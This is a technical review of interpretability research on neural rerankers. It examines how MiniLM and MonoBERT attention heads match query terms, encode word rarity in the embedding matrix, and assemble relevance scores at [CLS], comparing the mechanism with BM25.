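The softmax links a head's comparison of words to counting them, though this link is not obvious. The following derivation is an illustration, not a result from Lu and colleagues.

Take one query token and a document with *n* tokens that match it and *m* that do not. Suppose the head gives every non-matching token the same attention logit, *a*, and every matching token a logit that is higher by a fixed amount, *s*. Ignore the query's own tokens and the special tokens for now. The share of attention that goes to the matches is

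$$\frac{n\,e^{a+s}}{n\,e^{a+s}+m\,e^{a}}=\frac{n}{n+m\,e^{-s}}$$

The term-frequency part of BM25 has the same form. Apart from the constant factor *k*₁ + 1, it is *tf* / (*tf* + *k*₁·*L*), where *tf* is the term count and *L* is the length adjustment. The attention formula has *m*·exp(−*s*) in place of *k*₁·*L*. This term grows in proportion to the number of non-matching tokens, as *L* grows with document length when *b* is 1.

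If exp(*s*) is 20, a matching token gets 20 times the attention of a non-matching one. With 40 non-matching tokens, *m*·exp(−*s*) is 2, and with 80 it is 4.

| Matching tokens | Attention on matches, *m* = 40 | Attention on matches, *m* = 80 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| 5 | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 0.83 | 0.71 |

Down each column, each additional match adds less to the total attention on matches, because that total cannot exceed 1 and the matches increasingly take attention from one another. Across each row, the same number of matches receives less attention as the document gets longer. The softmax produces both saturation and a length penalty without being trained to do either.

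The same calculation can include similar words. If a similar word gets 5 times the attention of an ordinary token, it counts as a quarter of an exact match. In the shorter document, one similar word alone would receive 5/45 = 0.11 of the attention, compared with 0.33 for one exact match.

### The saturation and length tests

Lu and colleagues tested saturation with TFC2, which replaces up to five pronouns with the query term. In most matching heads, attention to the term rose sharply with the first occurrence and only slightly with later ones. Softmax produces the same pattern. With 20 non-matching tokens, the attention on matches would be 0.50 after one occurrence, 0.67 after two and 0.83 after five.

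The agreement makes the result believable but less informative. Any head that strongly prefers matching tokens should show some saturation, so the test cannot determine whether training produced a special rule for repeated terms. The data and the formula do seem to differ on attention to unrelated tokens. Under the formula, attention to each one should fall by two thirds between one match and five, but Lu and colleagues report that it stayed roughly constant. Their measure could miss such a fall because it adds up attention from all query tokens, most of which do not match the repeated term.

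They also argue that the heads signal more than whether a term is present. They describe an experiment that patches only the matching heads with TFC2 activations, and report that the output signal grows with the number of copies of the term. However, the plot they cite shows attention values, not patched scores. It supports the claim that attention grows with the number of copies, but doesn't show how much each extra copy adds to the score through these heads.

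The length test, which uses LNC1, is harder to interpret because Lu and colleagues report opposite results. In the main text, they write that attention decreases as irrelevant content increases, and take this as a sign that the heads adjust for length as BM25 does. In Appendix E, to which the main text refers for details, they write that attention increases for all document tokens, whether or not they match the query, and the plot there also shows an increase. They introduce this increase with the words "As expected", although they had predicted a decrease. In the preprint, they report only the increase.

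The way attention was measured may explain part of the conflict. The matching score sums attention to the whole document, including words that do not match. This sum would always be 1 if query tokens could attend only to the document, but it varies because query tokens, [CLS] and [SEP] also receive attention. Adding irrelevant sentences adds document tokens that can draw attention away from them.

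Suppose an ordinary token has a weight of 1 before normalisation, the single match has 20, and all tokens outside the document have 60 together. Doubling the number of ordinary document tokens from 40 to 80 then has opposite effects on the two measures:

| Measure | 40 ordinary tokens | 80 ordinary tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Attention on the match | 20/120 = 0.17 | 20/160 = 0.13 |
| Attention on the whole document | 60/120 = 0.50 | 100/160 = 0.63 |

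So the matching score can rise with length while attention on the match falls. But the plot in Appendix E shows attention to the selected terms, and with fixed logits a softmax cannot give an existing token more weight when new tokens are added. Either the extra sentences change the logits, or the normalisation reverses the trend. Lu and colleagues call the plotted value a "normalized sum" but do not define the normalisation.

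The relevance score fell as the irrelevant text grew, so MiniLM penalises such text somewhere. Lu and colleagues suggest that attention mixes several signals and that the model later learns to separate them, but they do not trace how. Their claim that matching heads apply a length penalty like BM25's is therefore unsupported as it stands. If the appendix is right, the matching score moves in the wrong direction and another part of the model has to correct for it. The evidence that the heads match terms, and that their response to repetition levels off, does not depend on the length test.

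### Heads that react to relevant passages

Path patching traces the effect of a word that an experimenter has added. Vast and colleagues instead looked for heads that behave differently on relevant and non-relevant passages, so they could use ordinary text and three models. *Understanding Matching Mechanisms in Cross-Encoders* (Vast, Van Cooten and Soulier, 2025), an earlier paper by three of the same researchers, argued that methods simpler than mechanistic interpretability can already give useful insights into matching.

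A head's score on a passage is the largest attention weight from each query token to any document token, averaged over the query tokens. Suppose the largest weights for "where", "is" and "wellesley" are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.7 on a relevant passage, and 0.1 each on a passage about something else. The averages are 0.3 and 0.1, so the head's contrast, the difference between them, is 0.2. The same quantity is also computed for attention from document tokens to query tokens.

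Vast and colleagues compare relevant passages with two kinds of non-relevant passage. Easy negatives are random documents from the collection. Hard negatives are documents that human assessors marked as non-relevant or that BM25 retrieved, and they often share words with the query. The comparison includes a passage only if the model's prediction agrees with its label. The results therefore cannot show how matching goes wrong when the model makes a mistake.

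In MiniLM, heads 4.9 and 7.9 had the most distinctive contrasts, and both are among Lu and colleagues' 13. Heads with a high contrast in one direction also had a high contrast in the other, so the same head matches words from query to document and from document to query. The contrasts were smaller against hard negatives, as expected if the heads react to shared words whether or not the passage answers the query. Heads 4.9 and 7.9 still stood out, but the two most prominent heads in MonoBERT-large did not.

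This measure detects matches but does not count them. When a document contains two copies of a word, each copy may receive less attention than a single copy would. In the softmax illustration with *m* = 40, adding a second match raises the total attention on matches from 0.33 to 0.50 but lowers the largest single weight from 0.33 to 0.25. The contrasts are therefore evidence that matching heads exist, but they do not test whether those heads compute term frequency.

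A separate ranking supports the overlap between the two studies. Vast and colleagues used neuron integrated gradients to rank all 144 heads in MiniLM by estimated importance. Eight of the top ten were among the 13 matching heads that Lu and colleagues identified, while a random choice of ten would include about one. The other five matching heads are 0.8, 6.3 and all three in layer 8.

### Same-token and different-token matches

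To distinguish exact matches from matches in meaning, Vast and colleagues added two measures. The first is the entropy of a query token's attention over the document, which is low when the attention falls on a few tokens. The second is the share of the attention between query and document that goes to an identical token. If a head's attention is more focused when the passage is relevant, and more of it goes to identical tokens, the head probably detects exact matches. If the attention is more focused but no more of it goes to identical tokens, the head may be detecting matches in meaning.

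| Model | Heads that favour identical tokens | Heads that focus on other tokens |
|---|---|---|
| MiniLM (layers 0–11) | 4.9, 7.9 | 9.2 |
| MonoBERT-base (layers 0–11) | 3.0, 4.3 | 8.2, 9.9 |
| MonoBERT-large (layers 0–23) | 11.13, 15.13 | 15.9, 17.9 |

Vast and colleagues give these as examples. They conclude that exact matching happens in early to middle layers and semantic matching in later ones, after the tokens have absorbed information from the surrounding text. This order is only a tendency, since in MonoBERT-large one head of each type is in layer 15.

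The labels "exact" and "semantic" are also rough. The comparison uses raw tokens, so it counts "college" and "colleges" as different, although BM25 with trimmed word endings would treat them as the same. Some apparently semantic matches may therefore be different forms of the same word. A head in the first column may also respond to similar words. Relevant passages contain more of the query's words than random ones, so even a head that matched both identical and similar words would send more attention to identical tokens. The classification is compatible with Lu and colleagues' finding that the same heads handle exact and similar words.

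Some heads in MiniLM put more attention between query and document when the passage is not relevant. In heads 3.8 and 9.9, attention from document tokens to query tokens is also more concentrated for these passages, though not on identical tokens. Heads 9.10 and 10.11 show a similar pattern from query tokens to document tokens. Vast and colleagues suggest that these heads detect signs of non-relevance, but say that they do not clearly understand the behaviour. None of the four is among the matching heads found by path patching, which traced the effect of an added match and so may well miss heads that react to the lack of one.

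### What makes a head match

A head can prefer matching words only if its query and key matrices give them high dot products. Vast and colleagues examined these matrices directly, following an approach from research on language models. They combined the two into one query-key matrix, *W*_QK = *W*_Qᵀ*W*_K. If *E*ᵢ and *E*ⱼ are the vectors of tokens *i* and *j* at the input of the layer, the attention logit from *i* to *j* is *E*ᵢᵀ*W*_QK*E*ⱼ, before division by the square root of the head's dimension.

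They split each vector into three parts. A query token's vector is q̄ + *x*ᵢ + *a*ᵢ, where q̄ is the average over many queries, *x*ᵢ holds the token's meaning and identity, and *a*ᵢ is whatever remains. A document token's vector is d̄ + *y*ⱼ + *b*ⱼ in the same way. The logit becomes

$$E_i^{\top}W_{QK}E_j=\bar q^{\top}W_{QK}\,\bar d+x_i^{\top}W_{QK}\,y_j+\epsilon$$

The first term depends only on which text each token belongs to, and the second on whether the two words go together. Multiplying out the vectors gives nine products, and ε is the sum of the other seven. Vast and colleagues hope that ε is close to zero in matching heads, but do not report its size.

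Both terms are useful to a reranker. The query's "wellesley" matches itself perfectly, so a head that compared only words would waste much of its attention on it. In the softmax illustration, one self-match would lower the attention on a single document match from 0.33 to 0.25. A first term that favours the other text would avoid this loss. The second term provides the advantage *s*. In MiniLM, whose heads have 32 dimensions, a match needs a raw logit about 17 higher to get 20 times the attention.

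For the first term, Vast and colleagues test whether q̄ᵀ*W*_QKd̄ is greater than d̄ᵀ*W*_QKd̄. For a query token, however, the softmax compares the scores of document tokens with those of other query tokens, so the matching test would be whether q̄ᵀ*W*_QKd̄ exceeds q̄ᵀ*W*_QKq̄. If *W*_QK is close to symmetric, their test does correspond to whether a document token attends more to the query than to its own text.

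For the second term, they use a singular value decomposition, which writes *W*_QK as a sum of pairs of directions, *u*ₖ and *v*ₖ, with strengths σₖ, and they measure Σσₖ *u*ₖ·*v*ₖ. This sum is large when the head responds to the same direction in both tokens, and it equals the trace of *W*_QK. For random vectors with independent entries of mean 0 and variance 1, the trace is the average logit of a vector paired with itself, while the average for two unrelated vectors is zero. A head with a large positive trace therefore tends to give its highest logits to tokens with similar vectors.

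Most of the matching heads that Vast and colleagues had identified scored high on both measures, but some did not. They conclude that the explanation needs more work. The analysis describes what the weights favour in general. They did not test whether changing the weights would stop the matching.

### Embeddings or context

The two studies differ on what the matching heads compare. Lu and colleagues conclude that the heads work mainly from embeddings, which contain no context, while Vast and colleagues conclude that the later heads match contextualised tokens. A head's depth is not enough to tell which it compares, because the residual stream carries each token's embedding to later layers, so a head in layer 8 can still compare two words largely by their original embeddings.

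The patching evidence for embeddings covers much of the set of matching heads. Lu and colleagues had time to test the inputs of only three (7.9, 4.9 and 2.1) for the preprint, but the published version shows results for ten. However, the experiment favors finding an effect from embeddings, because the two documents in a pair differ by one word and that difference enters the model as an embedding. The word also stands alone after the last sentence, where context adds little to its meaning. The result shows that the heads can match a stray word without help from earlier layers, but not that they ignore context when they match words inside a sentence.

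Vast and colleagues used natural passages, where context can matter, but their evidence for contextual matching is indirect. Head 9.2 is in a late layer and attends to tokens that differ from the query token, but it could still be pairing words with similar embeddings. Head 9.2 is also one layer above the last of Lu and colleagues' matching heads, so the two studies may partly describe different heads.

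An experiment could separate these possibilities by pairing a query about mortgages with two documents that contain a word such as "bank", one about rivers and one about loans. The embedding of "bank" is the same in both documents, apart from its position. If head 9.2 gave the word more attention in the document about loans, and patching that head's output raised the score, the head would have to be using context. Neither group has reported such a test.

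## Where the model stores how rare a word is

A reranker can find matches between one query and one document, but it cannot work out from them that "Wellesley" is rarer than "college", because rarity depends on the whole collection. If the model uses rarity, it must have learned that information in training and stored it in its weights. The obvious place to look is the embedding matrix, which holds one vector for each word piece in the vocabulary.

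Choi, Lim and colleagues (2022), in *Finding Inverse Document Frequency Information in BERT*, looked there with a linear probe. For a token with vector *z*, the probe predicts

$$\mathrm{IDF}_{\mathrm{pred}}(z)=w\cdot z+b$$

and training adjusts *w* and *b* to reduce the squared error. The researchers calculated the true IDF values from 3.2 million MS MARCO documents and ran the probe on search queries. For each test query, they correlated the predicted values of its tokens with the true ones.

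| Embeddings | Correlation with true IDF |
|---|---|
| Random vectors | 0.036 |
| Word2Vec | 0.783 |
| GloVe | 0.948 |
| BERT before ranking training | about 0.97 |
| BERT after ranking training | about 0.97 |

Word2Vec and GloVe are older methods that give each word one fixed vector. The random vectors are a control, because if the probe could memorise the IDF of each word piece, it would have done well on them too.

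The correlation weakens in later layers. In BERT without ranking training, it falls from 0.962 after the first layer to 0.802 after the last. It fell less in two versions tuned for ranking, which ended at 0.823 and 0.895. Both were forms of ColBERT, a ranker that encodes the query and the document separately and then compares their token vectors, so the study includes no cross-encoder.

This result is only a correlation, and Choi and colleagues warn that a ranker might not use the IDF information in its embeddings. Even their untuned BERT, which had not been trained to rank, has embeddings that predict IDF as well as the tuned ones do.

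### The top component of the embedding matrix

To test for a causal role, Lu and colleagues needed a part of the matrix that they could edit. They used singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into a sum of simple layers ordered by strength. MiniLM's embedding matrix has 30,522 rows, one per word piece, and 384 columns:

$$W_E=\sum_{i=0}^{383}\sigma_i\,u_i\,v_i^{\top}$$

Each *v*ᵢ is a direction in the embedding space. The matching *u*ᵢ has one number for each word piece, showing how far that piece lies along the direction, and σᵢ is the component's overall strength.

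In an invented two-dimensional example, σ₀ is 10 and *v*₀ is (0.8, 0.6). If the entry for "the" in *u*₀ is 0.5, the top component contributes 10 × 0.5 × (0.8, 0.6) = (4, 3) to the word's embedding. If the entry for "wellesley" is 0.1, the contribution is (0.8, 0.6). The other component supplies the rest of each embedding.

Lu and colleagues found that the top list, which they call U₀, has a correlation of −0.71 with IDF in MS MARCO, so higher entries tend to go with more common words. The minus sign is arbitrary, because reversing the signs of both *u*₀ and *v*₀ leaves the matrix unchanged.

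A correlation of −0.71 means that U₀ accounts for about half of the variation in IDF. The probe's higher figure, 0.97, suggests that other directions also hold information about rarity, although the two figures are not directly comparable because the probe's comes from different models and averages over queries. Probing MiniLM's embeddings again without the top component would show how much of this information remains.

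U₀ may also capture more than rarity. *Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic dimension for internal representations of neural networks* (2026) reports that BERT's token embeddings share a large common component, so they all point in roughly the same direction. Lu and colleagues do not mention subtracting the average embedding before the decomposition. If MiniLM's embeddings also share a direction, the top component would largely describe it, and U₀ would record how strongly each word's embedding points that way. Word frequency could well affect this, but editing U₀ might change more than a word's apparent rarity.

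### Pretraining or ranking training

The correlation with MS MARCO's IDF could arise even if the model learned rarity in pretraining, because word frequencies are similar across large English collections. BERT's pretraining also encourages learning these frequencies, since common words are the safest guess for a hidden word when the context offers few clues.

*Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head* (Kobayashi et al., 2023) traced this preference to a bias vector in the part of the model that predicts words. Without the bias, BERT gave rare words more probability and common words less. The vector also identifies a direction in the embedding matrix that corresponds to word frequency. When the researchers removed that direction from the smaller BERT's embeddings, the average cosine similarity between two words fell from 0.15 to 0.09. Frequency therefore explains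 part of why BERT's embeddings tend to point in similar directions.

The same pattern appears in models with no ranking training. *Low Anisotropy Sense Retrofitting (LASeR)* (2021) found word frequency in the top two principal components of BERT's contextual vectors. *Semantic burstiness across principal directions of textual variation* (2026) reports that the first principal component of GloVe vectors separates rare names from words such as "any" and "than".

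These results favour pretraining as the source, but MiniLM was pretrained by distillation, not by filling in hidden words. A frequency direction could still form during distillation because common words appear more often in the training text, but the BERT results do not show that one did.

Later training can also change the frequency direction. Kobayashi and colleagues trained GPT-2 small further on abstracts of machine-learning papers. The rank correlation between its frequency direction and word frequency in the abstracts rose from 0.38 to 0.62, while the correlation with word frequency in the original corpus fell from 0.78 to 0.73. The model was still trained to predict words, so a ranking loss might have a different effect.

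The untuned model is public, so it can be compared directly with the reranker. *cross_encoder_ft*, a Hugging Face model page by the user fklska, lists Microsoft's MiniLM-L12-H384-uncased as the reranker's base model. The test would be to decompose both models' embedding matrices and correlate each top component with IDF in MS MARCO and in general text. A correlation near −0.71 in the untuned model would point to pretraining as the source, while a much weaker one would point to ranking training. Words that are common in web passages but rare elsewhere would be the most informative. Lu and colleagues do not report this comparison.

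Ranking training seems to teach some attention heads to attend more to rare words, at least in models like ColBERT. Choi and colleagues also measured how closely attention from [CLS] followed IDF in BERT's last layer. Before ranking training, no head had a correlation above 0.078. In the fine-tuned ColBERT, two heads reached 0.440 and 0.513. Its embeddings predicted IDF no better than before, which suggests that the model had already stored rarity during pretraining.

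However, a model that learns to give some words more weight than others does not necessarily weight them by rarity. *SmallReason-ColBERT* (2026) describes a small ranker that learns a weight for every query token. Over about 12,000 tokens, the rank correlation between these weights and IDF was −0.02. The IDF values came from one earth-science collection while the queries covered twelve datasets, which may have weakened the correlation.

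### Changing a word's apparent rarity

Lu and colleagues tested whether MiniLM uses U₀ by editing it. For each query they made two documents, one repeating the query's first token and one repeating its second. The query "computer science department number" gives "computer computer computer" and "science science science". They then multiplied the entry for "computer" in U₀ by a factor *c* and scored both documents. With all other components unchanged, the embedding of token *t* becomes

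$$E'_t=E_t+(c-1)\,\sigma_0\,U_0(t)\,v_0$$

High entries go with common words, so the researchers multiplied entries by negative factors to make words look rarer. This works only if the entry is positive. A negative factor would raise a negative entry and make the word look more common.

Making "computer" look rarer raised the score of the "computer" document more than that of the "science" document. Making it look more common had the opposite effect. In head 10.1, one of the late heads that collect match information for [CLS], [CLS] also attended more to the edited token when it looked rarer and less when it looked more common.

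This is causal evidence that the top component affects the score, which the probes could not provide. But the effect is modest, and much smaller than the effect of ablating the matching heads. With scores shifted so that the unedited "computer" document averages zero, the plotted range is only −0.5 to 1.75, even though the scaling goes up to 40.

The trend is also not strictly monotonic. Lu and colleagues call it monotonic in the published paper but mention slight deviations when they lower a word's rarity. In their preprint, they report small reversals in both directions and take these as a sign that editing works best within a certain range.

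The size of the edits is another possible explanation. U₀ has unit length and 30,522 entries, so a typical entry is about 0.006, and multiplying it by 40 is likely to take it far outside the range of real words. BERT-style models also normalise each embedding before layer 0. If half of a word's squared length lies along *v*₀, then at a scale of 40 everything else that identifies the word makes up about 2.5% of the vector's length, and further scaling hardly changes the normalised vector. The effect should therefore level off, and it could reverse if the word becomes harder to recognise.

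It is less certain that the model uses this component as IDF. The query and the document share one embedding matrix, so the edit changes "computer" in both texts. This could raise the score by strengthening the match between them, without changing how much weight the model gives the word. Editing only the query's copy would separate the two explanations. The attention in head 10.1 supports the weighting explanation, but the researchers did not hold that attention fixed while editing the embedding, so they have not shown that the edit changes the score through it.

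Another weakness is that each document is one word repeated. Few real passages look like this, and the reranker's training data probably contained almost none. Many MS MARCO queries are questions, so the first token is often a word like "what" or "is". One of the examples pairs "Is is is" with "Wellesley Wellesley Wellesley". The averages may therefore reflect the effect of making common question words look rare more than any effect on names or topics.

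The experiment also does not test whether the model multiplies rarity by term count, as BM25 does. If it does, the same edit should have a larger effect when the document contains more copies of the word. A stronger test would use ordinary passages with one, two or three copies of a word such as "college" and replace that word's U₀ entry with that of a rarer word, which would keep the edit within a natural range.

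### Whether rarity and matching travel separately

BM25 computes rarity and term frequency separately, but the matching heads could combine them early by giving rare words higher matching scores. Lu and colleagues checked this by correlating U₀ with the matching score of each of the 13 heads. The correlations averaged 0.143, which indicates little linear relationship on average, though this average could hide stronger correlations with opposite signs in individual heads.

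The researchers also path-patched from the matching heads into the query vectors of the late scoring heads, and the score barely changed. They concluded that the scoring heads do not get their information about rarity from the matching heads.

The matching heads write at the positions of the query words, so they could also influence where [CLS] attends through those words' key vectors, which Lu and colleagues do not report patching. The result is therefore good evidence that an added match does not change [CLS]'s query vector, but weaker evidence that matching has no influence on where [CLS] attends.

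Information about a word's rarity could reach the scoring heads directly through the residual stream. Choi and colleagues could still recover IDF with probes after the tenth of BERT's twelve layers, with a correlation of 0.868 before ranking training and 0.889 in the fine-tuned ColBERT. If MiniLM retains the signal similarly well, a head in layer 10 could read a word's rarity from the word's own position without input from the matching heads.

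### Offensive words and new domains

Lu and colleagues tried two practical uses of these edits. The first was to counter the boost in relevance that some documents get when someone inserts an offensive word. They added single offensive words from a public list to harmless documents and kept the 17,537 cases in which the addition raised the score significantly. They then edited U₀ to reduce the added word's importance. After the edit, the altered document ranked below the original in 80.4% of cases.

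In one example, the researchers scaled the entry by −1,200 and reported an nDCG of 0.9861, a loss of 1.39%. The negative sign is puzzling, since negative factors were supposed to make a word more important. It would make sense if these words had negative entries in U₀, but the researchers do not explain it. A factor of that size also nearly erases everything else in the word's embedding. Replacing the embedding with a neutral vector might work just as well, and without that comparison the result is weak evidence about rarity.

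The small loss in ranking quality is also hard to interpret. The edit cannot affect a query-document pair that contains none of the edited word pieces. But if a listed word splits into several pieces, editing them could also affect harmless words that share those pieces.

In the other application, Lu and colleagues adjusted MiniLM's embeddings to match how rare words are in NFCorpus, a nutrition dataset, before fine-tuning the model on it. A word that is rare on the web may be common in nutrition texts, and so be of little use for telling which of those texts are relevant. They compared training the whole model with training only the embeddings, each with and without the adjustment, for ten epochs and with three random seeds.

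Training the whole model after the adjustment gave the best nDCG@1, which judges only the top result. The adjustment also helped when only the embeddings were trained. Without it, there was no significant difference between training the whole model and training only the embeddings. That comparison used three seeds and one dataset, so it is weak evidence that the two are equally good. Training only the embeddings still means training many parameters, because the word-piece matrix holds 11.7 million of MiniLM's 33 million.

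Choi and colleagues had earlier tried several simple ways to use IDF in fine-tuning, including a penalty meant to keep IDF readable in the upper layers, but none improved ranking. They suggest that their methods may have been too limited, or that pretrained BERT may already hold enough information about IDF.

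## How the score is assembled in the last layers

After MiniLM's matching heads find the query's words in the document, information about the matches is at the query tokens. The classifier receives only the vector at [CLS], so the model has to move the information there. Lu and colleagues traced it through two heads that pass this information from rare query tokens to the other query tokens, then through four heads in layer 10 that bring it to [CLS].

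### Sharing matches among the query tokens

Lu and colleagues call heads 8.10 and 9.11 query contextualization heads. In both, all query tokens attend mainly to the same one or two rare ones. This attention correlates with IDF at 0.781 in head 8.10 and 0.829 in 9.11. For the query "where is wellesley", the tokens "where" and "is" would both receive most of their input from "wellesley".

The evidence that these heads carry match information comes from path patching, which placed them between the matching heads and the late heads. Head 8.10 runs in parallel with the three matching heads in layer 8, so it can receive input only from the ten in layers 0 to 7, while 9.11 can receive input from all 13. Lu and colleagues report no ablation of the pair, so it is unclear how much the ranking depends on them.

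BM25 has no equivalent of this step. It scores each query term independently and adds the scores, so a match on "wellesley" affects only that term's score. In MiniLM, the vector at "where" can hold information about whether the document mentions Wellesley. Lu and colleagues think this amplifies the rare terms, but leave further study to future work.

Sharing could also let MiniLM do something BM25 cannot, such as give less credit for "college" when "wellesley" is missing from the document. The patching results don't show whether it does, because each test pair differs by one added word and the researchers did not examine how the value of one match depends on another.

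### The heads that fill [CLS]

Four heads (10.1, 10.4, 10.7 and 10.10) passed the cut-off for a direct effect on the logit. In these relevance scoring heads, [CLS] attends to the query tokens and collects the information they hold.

A simplified calculation shows how such a head could combine rarity with matching. Let *a*ᵢ be the attention weight from [CLS] to query token *i*, and let *m*ᵢ be the amount by which that token's value vector would raise the score. Ignoring layer normalisation and all later steps, the head contributes

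$$\sum_i a_i\,m_i$$

If *a*ᵢ grows with the word's rarity and *m*ᵢ with its soft term frequency, this has the same form as BM25's sum over the query terms.

The main difference is that the attention weights cannot add up to more than 1. A longer query gives BM25 more terms to add, whereas the head divides a fixed amount of attention among more tokens. This would not change the ranking if the division depended only on the query, because it would be the same for every document. But [CLS] can also attend to document tokens, so the amount left for the query may vary between documents.

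Lu and colleagues report that the four heads cover different ranges of rarity, with 10.1 on the rarest query words, 10.4 and 10.7 on medium to rare ones, and 10.10 on common ones. The average correlation between attention and IDF is 0.67. In their preprint, Lu and colleagues give the figures for each head:

| Head | Correlation of attention with IDF | Attention-weighted average IDF |
|---|---|---|
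| 10.1 | 0.878 | 2.704 |
| 10.4 | 0.780 | 2.171 |
| 10.7 | 0.798 | 1.983 |
| 10.10 | 0.206 | 1.457 |

These figures support a weaker claim. Heads 10.4 and 10.7 also seem to favour the rarest words, but less strongly than 10.1 does. If they favoured words of medium rarity instead, their correlations would probably be well below 0.78. The preprint describes head 10.10's association with IDF as negative, but the correlation is weakly positive. The head may spread its attention fairly evenly. The average IDF under equal attention would settle this, but the preprint does not give it.

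The causal evidence about rarity is also limited to one head. Editing a word's apparent rarity changed how much [CLS] attended to that word in head 10.1, which Lu and colleagues chose because it had the highest correlation with IDF and the largest patching effect. For the other three heads, the link to rarity is only a correlation. They also left the feed-forward steps for later work, and those in layers 10 and 11 can change the vector at [CLS] after the four heads have written to it.

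### "Where is Wellesley" from match to score

Lu and colleagues illustrate the whole computation with the query "Where is Wellesley" and the passage "Wellesley is a college in Massachusetts". They use three matching heads that each give every query token a matching score. In one head, "wellesley" scores 1 for the exact match and 0.3 for the related word "college", a total of 1.3. They then multiply each word's matching scores by that word's rarity value.

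| Query token | Matching scores | Average | Rarity | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| where | 0.5, 0.78, 0.2 | 0.49 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| is | 1, 1, 1 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| wellesley | 1.3, 1.002, 1.52 | 1.27 | 0.69 | 0.88 |

The paper gives a final score of 0.92 but doesn't state how the three heads are weighted. Equal weights, as in the table, give 0.93, and "wellesley" supplies 95% of that score.

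The numbers in the example cannot be measurements, because all three matching scores for "wellesley" exceed 1. A matching score is the sum of one query token's attention to the document, so it can be at most 1. The example illustrates how the proposed circuit would work, but is not evidence that it works that way.

The arithmetic also leaves out the sharing step, although the accompanying diagram includes it. Suppose heads 8.10 and 9.11 add half of the average matching score for "wellesley", or 0.64, to every query token, including "wellesley" itself. The effect depends on how [CLS] then divides its attention:

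| Weights that [CLS] gives the query tokens | Share of score from the "wellesley" match, before sharing | After sharing |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to rarity | 95% | 97% |
| Equal | 46% | 68% |

Sharing match information among the query words hardly matters when they are weighted in proportion to their rarity, because the score already comes almost entirely from "wellesley". But it matters a lot when the weights are equal, because [CLS] then also receives information about the "wellesley" match from "where" and "is".

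This complicates the idea that each scoring head handles words of a particular rarity. By layer 10, the vector at "is" may contain more information about the match on "wellesley" than about the match on "is". Attention shows only which position [CLS] receives information from, so head 10.10 could be collecting information about "wellesley" even when it attends to "is".

### What [CLS] does before the last layers

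[CLS] takes part in attention from layer 0, but it seems to hold little information about relevance through most of the network. Attention from other tokens may go to [CLS] when it isn't needed elsewhere. Researchers call this "no-op" attention, after the programming term for an instruction that does nothing.

When a matching head finds no match for "where" in the document, its attention weights still have to add up to 1, so it may give most of the weight, say 0.9, to [CLS] or [SEP]. If the value vector there is close to zero, the head adds almost nothing to the representation of "where". If the value vector is the same for every input, the head adds a constant, which carries no information about the document. Vast and colleagues (2025) suggest that heads in the early and middle layers attend mainly to [SEP] and [CLS] when they cannot perform their usual role.

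An ablation supports the idea that [CLS] matters little in the early layers. Vast and colleagues blocked all attention into [CLS], including from [CLS] to itself, up to a chosen layer. Performance fell only when the block reached the last few layers, especially in MiniLM and MonoBERT-base. In their other attention ablations, the remaining attention weights could still depend on the blocked tokens, but this test avoids that leak because it leaves no weights into [CLS]. When the block covers every layer, [CLS] has the same vector for every document, and the ranking is no better than random.

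The ablation shows that [CLS] doesn't need to collect anything early, but it may do so anyway. If the block ends at layer 6, the remaining layers can still supply whatever [CLS] missed. Vast and colleagues therefore also passed the [CLS] vector from each layer through the model's final classifier. The predictions for relevant and non-relevant passages were very similar up to layer 7 in MiniLM and up to layer 18 in MonoBERT-large. In MonoBERT-base, they diverged at around layer 3 and soon came close to the model's final predictions.

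MonoBERT-base seems to place relevance information in [CLS] early, but it still ranks well if [CLS] receives nothing until near the end, so the early information is probably redundant. The researchers acknowledge that the classifier test could miss relevance information that an earlier layer holds in another form, because the classifier learned to interpret only final-layer vectors.

### How quickly each model fills [CLS]

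Vast and colleagues used neuron integrated gradients and learned attention masks to find the layers that send important information to [CLS]. In MiniLM, the gradients identified one or two layers and the masks identified three. Most of the information came from the query tokens. This agrees with the path-patching result that all four scoring heads are in layer 10 and collect information from the query.

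MonoBERT-large assembles the score over more layers than MiniLM and uses both the query and the document. Judging by the gradients, attention from [CLS] to itself in the last layer is also important on some groups of datasets. MonoBERT-base also takes more layers and uses both texts, but attention from [CLS] to itself seems to matter little, as in MiniLM. The gradients are better evidence than the masks for MonoBERT-large's pattern, since the masks worked less well for that model.

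*MICE* (2026), which proposes a more efficient cross-encoder, summarises the earlier findings as a rough flow of information from document tokens to query tokens and then to [CLS]. That summary fits MiniLM better than it fits the MonoBERT models, in which information also flows directly from document tokens to [CLS].

Vast and colleagues find signs that query tokens collect information late in both MonoBERT models. In the very last layers, attention from query tokens to document tokens is stronger in some heads when the passage is relevant, and its entropy is higher. They conclude that the query tokens gather raw signals from many document tokens before passing them on.

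The entropy figure is weaker evidence for this than it seems. The calculation uses the raw attention weights on the document, which need not add up to 1. If a query token gives each of ten document tokens a weight of 0.01, the entropy is 0.46. If each weight rises to 0.05, the entropy rises to 1.50, although the attention is spread just as evenly over the same ten tokens. The result may therefore mean only that the query attends more to relevant documents overall.

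### When relevant and non-relevant pairs become separable

To avoid relying on the final classifier, Vast and colleagues turned to linear discriminant analysis. This method looks for a direction *w* along which the groups lie far apart while the members of each group stay close together. In its standard form, it maximises

$$J(w)=\frac{w^{\top}S_B\,w}{w^{\top}S_W\,w}$$

where *S*_B measures the variation between the group averages and *S*_W the variation within the groups. Here the groups are relevant passages, hard negatives and easy negatives. The researchers projected each vector onto the best one or two directions and measured how accurately its position there predicted its group.

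They did this in every layer for [CLS], each of the first six query tokens, and the average of the document tokens. They also compared the vectors after the attention step, the raw feed-forward output, and the vectors after that output was added to the residual stream.

| Model | Where accuracy rises through the layers | Proposed explanation |
|---|---|---|
| MiniLM | [CLS], query and document | Query and document tokens refine the signal before [CLS] receives it |
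| MonoBERT-base | [CLS], plus late feed-forward outputs at query and document tokens | A mixture of the two strategies |
| MonoBERT-large | [CLS], with a similar but partial rise at query tokens | [CLS] receives raw signals and refines them in place |

Results from the final classifier support the explanation for MonoBERT-large. At layers 20 and 21, the feed-forward output at [CLS] already pointed towards the correct label, but the residual stream did so only in the next layers. The feed-forward steps therefore seem to do part of the relevance computation after attention has brought the information to [CLS]. In MiniLM and MonoBERT-base, attention itself appeared to bring in a usable relevance signal.

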